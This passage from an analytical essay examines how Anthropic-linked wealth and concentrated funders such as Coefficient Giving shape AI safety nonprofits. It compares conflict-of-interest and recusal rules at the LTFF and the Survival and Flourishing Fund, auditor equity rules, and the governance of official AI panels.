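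Employees' views vary more than this suggests. In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement asking the White House to slow their companies down, according to Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026). Some OpenAI staff have also spent money opposing the political group of OpenAI's president. But a rule that slows every company leaves Anthropic's position against its rivals much the same. An employee could support such a rule and still refuse to fund a group that attacks Anthropic in particular.

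"Starve" is also too strong a word given the amount of money. If employees gave critics 2% of their pledged shares and of the match, the critics would get $1.3 billion, or about $130 million a year at a 10% payout. Redwood Research spent $2.9 million in 2024. A more plausible worry is that critics will grow more slowly than groups whose work the donors like, and so have less influence.

If the employees in the donation programme, who number about 2,650, decide separately, a critic needs to persuade only a few of them. If most of them follow the same two or three advisers, the critic has to persuade those advisers instead. Pirate Wires expects a small group of organisations, such as Coefficient and Longview, to become very powerful in this way. Reich says rich donors want to be effective, to spend their money while they are alive and to avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only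 two of the three unless they hand the money to an organisation like Coefficient. Berger expects some new donors to defer to existing organisations, but "well under 50 percent".

The essay behind the argument predicts that by 2031 Anthropic shares will supply more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits, and that groups that have called for binding limits on AI companies will have grown more slowly than the rest of the field. Slower growth could also mean that donors judged those groups' work to be worse, so a better test would compare what Anthropic's employees fund with what donors who have similar views but no AI shares fund.

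### Who pays the evaluators

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* also alleges that the groups that check AI companies depend on money connected to those companies. Some of its numbers are unreliable. It gives $336 million first as Coefficient's spending on AI safety since 2017, and later as Coefficient's spending on all causes since 2011. The true total for all causes is over $8 billion. Each link in the paper's argument should therefore be checked separately.

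Redwood depends heavily on Coefficient. Its tax filings reportedly show revenue of $10 million in 2023 and only $22,060 in 2024. Large swings are common because American nonprofits often count a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the funder promises it. Redwood still had $6.5 million, enough for two more years at its rate of spending. Coefficient's November 2025 grant, which TNW puts at $36.6 million, was more than 12 times what Redwood spent in 2024.

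The link from Coefficient to Anthropic is weaker. Besides the Facebook fortune and the transferred shares, it consists mainly of friendships, a marriage and former colleagues. When an interviewer raised the subject, Berger said, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He also defended paying for outside scrutiny of the companies, saying that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves" and that governments move more slowly than philanthropy.

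Berger is right about where the money comes from today, but that could change quickly. At a 10% payout, Anthropic's founders and employees would give away about $18 billion a year. If they gave only 11% of that through Coefficient, it would come to about $2 billion, as much as Coefficient expects to give to all its causes in 2026. So Anthropic shares could become Coefficient's largest source of money even if new donors defer to Coefficient as little as Berger predicts. Redwood would then get most of its funding from shareholders of a company it examines.

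The charge fits METR less well. Its predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, but METR has since sought donors elsewhere, including the Pew Charitable Trusts. Anthropic and OpenAI let it use their models for free but did not pay it. METR needs access to the companies' models, though, and they can refuse it at any time. No other donor can replace that access.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades 12 AI companies on 65 safety criteria, has the most direct connection. Tallinn is its main funder, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and an Anthropic researcher on SaferAI's advisory board has commented on how the grades are calculated. The article found no published policy on conflicts of interest. Anthropic consistently ranks first, but SaferAI has lowered its score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9, then to about 1.7. The lower scores are some evidence against favouritism,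 but they don't show whether Anthropic deserves first place, because a grader could be strict with every company and still choose criteria that suit one of them.

Coefficient's grantees have felt free to criticise developers. The Center for AI Safety got nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023, and later led the November 2026 campaign against Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving of Resolution, another Coefficient grantee, signed the campaign's statement. In late 2024, a member of Open Philanthropy's AI staff wrote that the leading companies were "creating enormous risks to humanity" and that grantees criticised them too rarely. The foundation then produced a list of examples, which wrongly included two journalists it had never funded but also included real grantees.

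A count of public criticism misses the groups that stayed quiet or never started, and nobody knows how many there are. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2024 that some organisations might prefer donors without its connections to AI companies. It said it advised more than 20 other donors and could recommend these organisations to them. This helps only if those donors accept the recommendations, and they turned down most of the ones Open Philanthropy made.

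Some applicants are more troubled by the small number of funders than by where the money comes from. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety group, asked Coefficient for $1 million and didn't get it. He described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Thousands of Anthropic employees with their own money could give people like him somewhere else to apply, though a group that wanted to investigate Anthropic might still have to apply to Coefficient.

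## Rules for handling conflicts and combining opinions

AI safety funders wrote most of their conflict-of-interest rules for their own staff and seldom extended them to the outside experts they consult. The rules still matter for company researchers because some have served as fund managers, and funders could apply many of the rules to advisers too. Any such rule removes some bias, but the funder also loses some knowledge.

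### Coefficient Giving's lists of ties

Coefficient Giving requires every grant investigator to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their grants. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors, people they have mentored, and anyone who supports them financially. Investigators update it at least once a year. Coefficient's lawyers then consult leadership and recommend what to do about each conflict. The investigator may have to tell the people who approve the grant, accept an independent reviewer, or withdraw from the case.

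The choice depends on how strong the conflict is, how likely it is to cause bias or look unfair, and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. The last condition is sensible, but it weakens the rule in small fields, where conflicts are most common. If the only two people who understand a probing method are the applicant's housemate and business partner, Coefficient may have to take their advice and tell the approvers about the conflicts. This keeps the expertise but removes little bias, because the approvers still have to guess how much to discount the advice.

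Adding an independent reviewer is usually the best of the three measures because it brings in knowledge instead of removing it. But on a specialised technical grant, a reviewer with no tie to the applicant may well work for an AI company and so have a different conflict.

Coefficient's policy applies to "team members", and the public summary doesn't mention outside advisers. Suppose an investigator with no tie to the applicant asks an Anthropic researcher about a proposed grant for a public scorecard of AI companies. The investigator has nothing to declare, and the approvers might read that an expert doubts the grades would be reliable without learning that the scorecard would grade the expert's employer. Coefficient's full policy is internal and may deal with this. If it doesn't, the investigator could list in the write-up each adviser's employer, any shares they own in AI companies, and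 any tie to the applicant. Coefficient would still get nearly all of the advisers' knowledge, unless some refused to disclose this information.

Coefficient also bars its staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list. A trading ban doesn't require anyone to sell, so a grantmaker who came from an AI company could apparently keep any shares they already held, though they should include them on the yearly list if the shares were relevant to their grants.

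The policy now discourages staff from joining nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees, and suggests that they attend as observers instead. An earlier summary from Open Philanthropy had no section on board membership. The current policy would still allow a seat like Karnofsky's on OpenAI's board, but the foundation generally advises against it.

### From public to internal disclosure

Open Philanthropy used to disclose relationships on its public grant pages. In August 2017 it stopped doing so by default and removed most of the old disclosures, because it thought some of them had needlessly invaded the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand a grant. The note about Karnofsky's housemates and engagement, published with the OpenAI grant five months earlier, is still there, though a similar grant today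 might not carry one.

There are good reasons for the change. The people who approve grants still learn of the conflict and can act on it, and staff may be more willing to disclose a romantic relationship to the foundation's lawyers than on its website.

But internal disclosure works badly when the person with the conflict runs the organisation, as Karnofsky did, because the people who hear about it are mostly subordinates. Outsiders also can't notice a pattern across many grants. Coefficient could publish each year how many grants had a declared conflict and how it handled those conflicts, without revealing anyone's romantic relationships.

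### Recusal at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund drafted unusually specific rules in 2020. The *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy* supplemented a broader policy on direct financial and professional ties to grantees:

| Fund member's tie to the applicant | Required step |
|---|---|
| Close family, or a romance that is current or ended within the past year | Recusal |
| A substantial romance that ended more than a year ago | Public disclosure |
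| A shared home | Public disclosure |
| A very close friend or partner who works for the applicant | Public disclosure |
| Close friendship, with about four hours a month together | Disclosure |
| A joint project with at least $10,000 at stake or over 50 hours of work | Disclosure |
| Ordinary friendship | None |

These rules would have required Karnofsky to disclose that he lived with two OpenAI researchers (his foundation did disclose this), but he could still have decided on the grant.

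The draft was weaker on conflicts involving a fund member's employer. It asked members to consider whether an applicant competed with one of their own projects, but only as guidance. Nothing in the list clearly covered a member who worked at an AI company and had to judge a proposal to investigate that company.

One reader thought the draft far too lax and wanted recusal for close friends and active collaborators. The drafter replied that recusal tends to stop good grants from being made. Usually, the drafter said, only one fund member had the expertise to investigate an application in a reasonable time, and when that person withdrew, nobody else argued for it. The drafter added that strict rules would penalize projects for getting to know grantmakers, and gave the example of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that some Open Philanthropy staff had helped create.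 Those staff knew more about it than anyone else at the foundation, partly because of that work.

Another participant saw little downside to recusal, because the other members could still vote for the grant and the recused member could still supply information. The drafter answered that, in practice, recused members stop arguing for the grant.

Recusal may remove very little bias if recused members still tell the others about the project. Suppose five fund members score a project, and one of them, a friend of the applicant, scores it 3 points too high. If the other four are unbiased, the average is 0.6 points too high, and excluding the friend's score corrects it. But if the friend's account of the project leads each of the others to score it 2 points too high, the average is 2.2 points too high with the friend's score and 2 points too high without it. Recusal therefore works best when the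 others can check what the recused person tells them, which they often can't do in a small fund with one expert on each subject.

The fund's draft policy relied on public disclosure and used recusal sparingly. A later working policy, which covered the fund and others run by the same organisation, made recusal the default and no longer required the fund to disclose conflicts or recusals publicly. Recused people could not join the discussion or read the evaluation, but colleagues could still ask for their opinion, as they might ask any outside referee.

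If recusal left nobody able to judge an application, the managers would try to pass it to another good grantmaker. If they couldn't, they preferred an evaluation with a conflict of interest to no evaluation or a much worse one. In the policy's example, the applicant's housemate was the only person with the right knowledge. The chair and the executive director would discuss the case carefully and might still make the grant.

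This preference is reasonable for a $20,000 research grant, where the funder would otherwise reject an idea nobody has understood. It is harder to defend for a grant of several million dollars, because the funder could afford to pay someone from another field to spend a month learning the subject.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't hold a single vote on each grant. Its method, the S-process, gives several recommenders separate budgets and has software spend them in turn. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, and the announcement by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) of an earlier round, it works roughly like this:

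1. Organisations apply, and a group of "speculators" can give them quick early grants. In 2024, at least $10,000 from speculators guaranteed a place in the main round.
2. Recommenders declare their conflicts of interest, and the others vote on whether to bar them from particular applications.
3. For each application, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve can fall but not rise.
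4. Recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
5. Tallinn, the main donor, decides how much money to put behind each recommender.
6. The software goes round the recommenders. On each turn, it gives $1,000 of a recommender's budget to the application where that person thinks the next dollar would do the most good, counting what everyone has already given.
7. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

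A small example shows what barring someone does. A company researcher and an academic have $300,000 each and spend $100,000 a turn. They are considering a probing project run by the researcher's close friend, a public scorecard that would grade the researcher's employer, and a training course. They value each project's first, second and third $100,000 as follows:

| Recommender | Probes | Scorecard | Course |
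|---|---|---|---|
| Company researcher | 9, 8, 7 | 1, 0, 0 | 6, 3, 1 |
| Academic | 7, 2, 1 | 8, 6, 3 | 5, 4, 2 |

The researcher goes first:

| Turn | Whose money | With no recusal | With the researcher barred from funding probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researcher | Probes (9) | Course (6) |
| 2 | Academic | Scorecard (8) | Scorecard (8) |
| 3 | Researcher | Probes (8) | Course (3) |
| 4 | Academic | Scorecard (6) | Probes (7) |
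| 5 | Researcher | Probes (7) | Course (1) |
| 6 | Academic | Course (5) | Scorecard (6) |

Recusal cuts the probing project's funding from $300,000 to $100,000. The project still gets some money because the academic also likes it and funds it when the researcher can't. The course gains the other $200,000 because the researcher's whole budget must still be allocated.

Whether this is an improvement depends on whose numbers are right. By the academic's numbers, recusal raises the total value of the grants from 29 to 32. By the researcher's, it lowers the total from 31 to 20. If p is the probability that the researcher's numbers are the right ones, the expected gain and loss are equal when:

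3 × (1 − p) = 11 × p, so p = 3/14 ≈ 21%

If the funder thinks the researcher's chance of being right is above this threshold, it should let the researcher advise despite the conflict. The threshold depends on the numbers chosen, and real recommenders don't share a common scale. But in general, recusal does the most harm when only the recused person knows about large differences between projects.

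### Biased against a project

The researcher in the example also has a reason to oppose the scorecard. Barring the researcher from judging it would change nothing, because the researcher wasn't going to fund it and the academic gives it $200,000 either way. The S-process therefore protects projects from hostile recommenders fairly well, as long as someone else wants to fund them. It protects less well against favouritism, since one recommender can fund a friend without anyone else's support.

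Averaging has the opposite weakness. If the two recommenders averaged their numbers and spent the $600,000 together, the scorecard would get only $100,000, because the researcher's low scores would count against it. Ignoring the researcher's scores for the scorecard would bring that back to $200,000. A funder that averages its advisers' opinions therefore has more reason to recuse someone whose employer a project would examine.

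The Survival and Flourishing Fund also uses some averaging, by adding a simulated recommender whose curves are the average of everyone's. In 2025, that recommender directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the $34.33 million total, according to the Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Three groups of human recommenders, called the Main, Freedom and Fairness Tracks, directed the rest.

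FAR.AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the simulated recommender, which suggests that many people liked it moderately. SaferAI, which grades AI companies, got $307,000 of its $311,000 from the three people on the Freedom Track and nothing from the simulated recommender. Averaging all 12 people's opinions might have left it unfunded. The others may have had good reasons to rank it lower, but a group that examines companies is safer when it needs only one supporter.

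Recommenders can publicly dissociate themselves from a grant but can't block it. At least two dissociated themselves from a $667,000 grant to Ovelle Bio, but the company still appeared on the final list.

### MIRI's leaders as recommenders

Two of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's six Main Track recommenders in 2025, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, led MIRI, which was also an applicant. The fund recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI that year. It had recommended $54,000 the year before, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

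The details make this less worrying than it looks. The Main Track supplied only $46,000, or 0.3% of the money it directed, and the Freedom Track supplied the rest. The fund didn't announce whether Soares and Bourgon had withdrawn from judging MIRI, but they clearly directed little money to it. About $1.4 million of the total was a matching pledge, which MIRI would receive only if it raised the same amount from other donors.

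Mowshowitz was on the Freedom Track in both 2024 and 2025. After the 2024 round, he wrote that MIRI needed more than his whole budget and had a case other donors could easily understand. In 2025, the track directed $14 million, up from $3.3 million the year before, so it could afford larger grants. The two MIRI leaders may still have influenced the Freedom Track's members, since the fund lets recommenders talk to each other as much as they like.

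### Anonymous recommenders and trusted friends

Outsiders could notice MIRI's possible conflict only because Soares and Bourgon let the fund publish their names. Three of the 12 recommenders in 2025 stayed anonymous, as did six of the 12 in 2024. If budgets within each track were equal in 2025, the three anonymous recommenders would have directed almost $10 million. The budgets probably weren't equal, but the sum was clearly large.

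Irene Solaiman, one of the nine people named in 2025, used to work at OpenAI. The three anonymous recommenders might also work, or have worked, for an AI company. Tallinn knows who they are and can give them less money if he distrusts them, so anonymity doesn't stop him from managing a conflict. Anonymity may also attract company researchers who wouldn't criticise a well-known applicant under their own names. But outsiders can't check whether he has allowed for any conflicts of interest.

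The speculators have influence too, and some of them are also anonymous. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says more than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had first received a speculation grant. A company researcher among the speculators could therefore affect which projects the recommenders see.

Conflict rules also don't cover the trust that recommenders place in people they know. Mowshowitz had well over 100 applications to judge and rarely spent more than an hour on the phone with an applicant. He felt most confident when he could check an achievement himself, or when someone he trusted was on the project or vouched for it. He admitted that this favoured insiders and that he had probably not corrected for it enough. A company researcher who vouches for a friend isn't a recommender, so the rules don't require them to declare the friendship.

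Time was even shorter in 2026, when there were about 200 applications. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender from that round complained that many colleagues lacked experience and that none had the information professional grantmakers keep about applicants. Someone on the fund's side replied that recommenders only had to skim the full list and form opinions on 50, and that they divided the work among themselves.

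The critic also described persuading a colleague to change curves that put no value on giving any applicant more than $1.7 million. Another recommender, who may have been that colleague, said the original curves had made more sense in context. The exchange may have improved the grants, but a recommender with a hidden interest could influence other people's curves in the same way. The fund could ask recommenders to save their first curves and note who persuaded them to make changes. It already lets them publish their initial and final curves if they protect other people's anonymity.

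### Equity rules for auditors

Rules for auditors could help funders decide which tasks to give a person who owns company shares. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a system in which outside auditors would see AI companies' confidential information and check their claims about safety and security. They recommended different rules for different roles:

| Role in the audit | Shares in the audited company | Other safeguards |
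|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor | No direct holdings | Disclose indirect conflicts, and possibly sign the findings |
| Other participant | Allowed | Disclose any holdings |
| Recent company employee | Depends on the role | Work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question |

Brundage and colleagues worried that a stricter rule would leave too few qualified people, because many experts on the most advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it. Suppose that, of 100 possible auditors, 20 own shares only in company A, 20 only in company B, and 20 only in company C. Barring people only from auditing a company they own shares in leaves 80 candidates for each audit, while barring everyone who owns shares in any of the three leaves 40.

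The narrower rule would still let someone with OpenAI shares lead an audit of Anthropic, and they might profit from a harsh report. The auditor would have to disclose this indirect conflict, but it wouldn't necessarily disqualify them.

It is also hard to define what counts as owning shares, and shares can't always be sold quickly. An auditor may own a little of an AI company through an index fund. Former employees of private companies often can't sell at short notice, and Anthropic's lock-up shows that a stock market listing doesn't immediately change this.

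One objection is that a lead auditor could simply put their name to work done by a subcontractor who owns shares. Brundage and colleagues accept this, but point out that it could happen under any rule. They suggest having lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

A funder could divide its work in the same way. An investigator who owns no shares in AI companies would write the recommendation and take responsibility for it, and a company researcher would answer a specific question, such as whether a probing method still works on very large models. The funder would lose little knowledge, because the researcher would still contribute what outsiders don't know. It would also keep the researcher away from broader questions where the employer's interests matter more, such as whether the field needs a scorecard of AI companies. The arrangement would fail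 if the investigator knew too little to ask the right question or to notice a misleading answer.

Auditors can also depend on a client for their income. In other industries, regulators often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. Brundage and colleagues think the limit might have to be higher for AI because there are few leading companies. Many AI safety nonprofits would fail such a test if it applied to their donors. Redwood, for instance, gets far more than 15% of its money from Coefficient.

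Some of the proposal's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, which assess AI companies and might get more work if auditing became standard. This is no reason to reject the proposal, but funders should ask who would benefit from it, as they would with a company's list of research priorities.

### Asking reviewers to look for bias

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) disclosed such interests in unusual detail. It ranked projects that could make AI systems more secure, using interviews with more than 20 experts and a workshop. Three of the 12 authors worked for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI systems. The disclosure identified the recommendations that could bring Irregular business, including standards for security testing, which ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Another author had co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring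 AI agents, and the disclosure also linked that company to particular recommendations.

The research organisation RAND then asked reviewers with no financial interest in the recommendations to assess the paper. The reviewers read the disclosure first and had to judge whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could have favoured the authors with conflicts of interest, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

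Gekker and colleagues justify this by citing research that reviewers examine a paper more closely when they know about its authors' conflicts. But the 2019 journal experiment found no such effect on reviewers' ratings. The RAND process may still work better, because it gives reviewers specific questions about bias instead of leaving them to decide what to do with a disclosure. It also lets people with conflicts contribute what they know. The disclosure, however, covers only four authors and doesn't mention Nicole Nichols of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that might also gain if customers spent more on protecting AI systems.

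A funder could use the same method for a call for proposals. After company researchers suggest topics, someone who owns no shares in AI companies could check which topics would help the researchers' employers and which obvious topics are missing. This would address the researchers' influence over the choice of topics, which recusal from individual grants can't prevent.

### Official panels

AI companies have commented on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, but its writers have the final say. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and most of the writers come from universities and nonprofits. About 30 countries and several international organisations have nominated people to advise the writers.

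This arrangement keeps much of what company staff are free to share, since they can still correct technical mistakes, but limits their power over the conclusions. It matters a good deal who has the final say. Anthropic also commented on METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, but in that case the company could edit the text. The arrangement has two weaknesses. Writers can't easily check comments based on confidential results, and academics among them may have company grants or part-time company jobs.

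The United Nations relies more on disclosure. In August 2025, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 people, who serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts. The rules exclude UN employees but not company employees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, which limits any single company to 5% of the seats but doesn't limit the industry's total share.

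The European Union has the strictest rule. Under its AI Act, members of the scientific panel must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and must publish a declaration of interests. The panel advises the EU's AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. Companies take part through a separate advisory forum, alongside civil society groups and academics.

The EU loses less knowledge by excluding company staff than a foundation would. The AI Office can require providers of general-purpose models to hand over documents and can appoint independent experts to test the models. A foundation can only ask for information, and if it barred company researchers from advising, it might never learn what they know.
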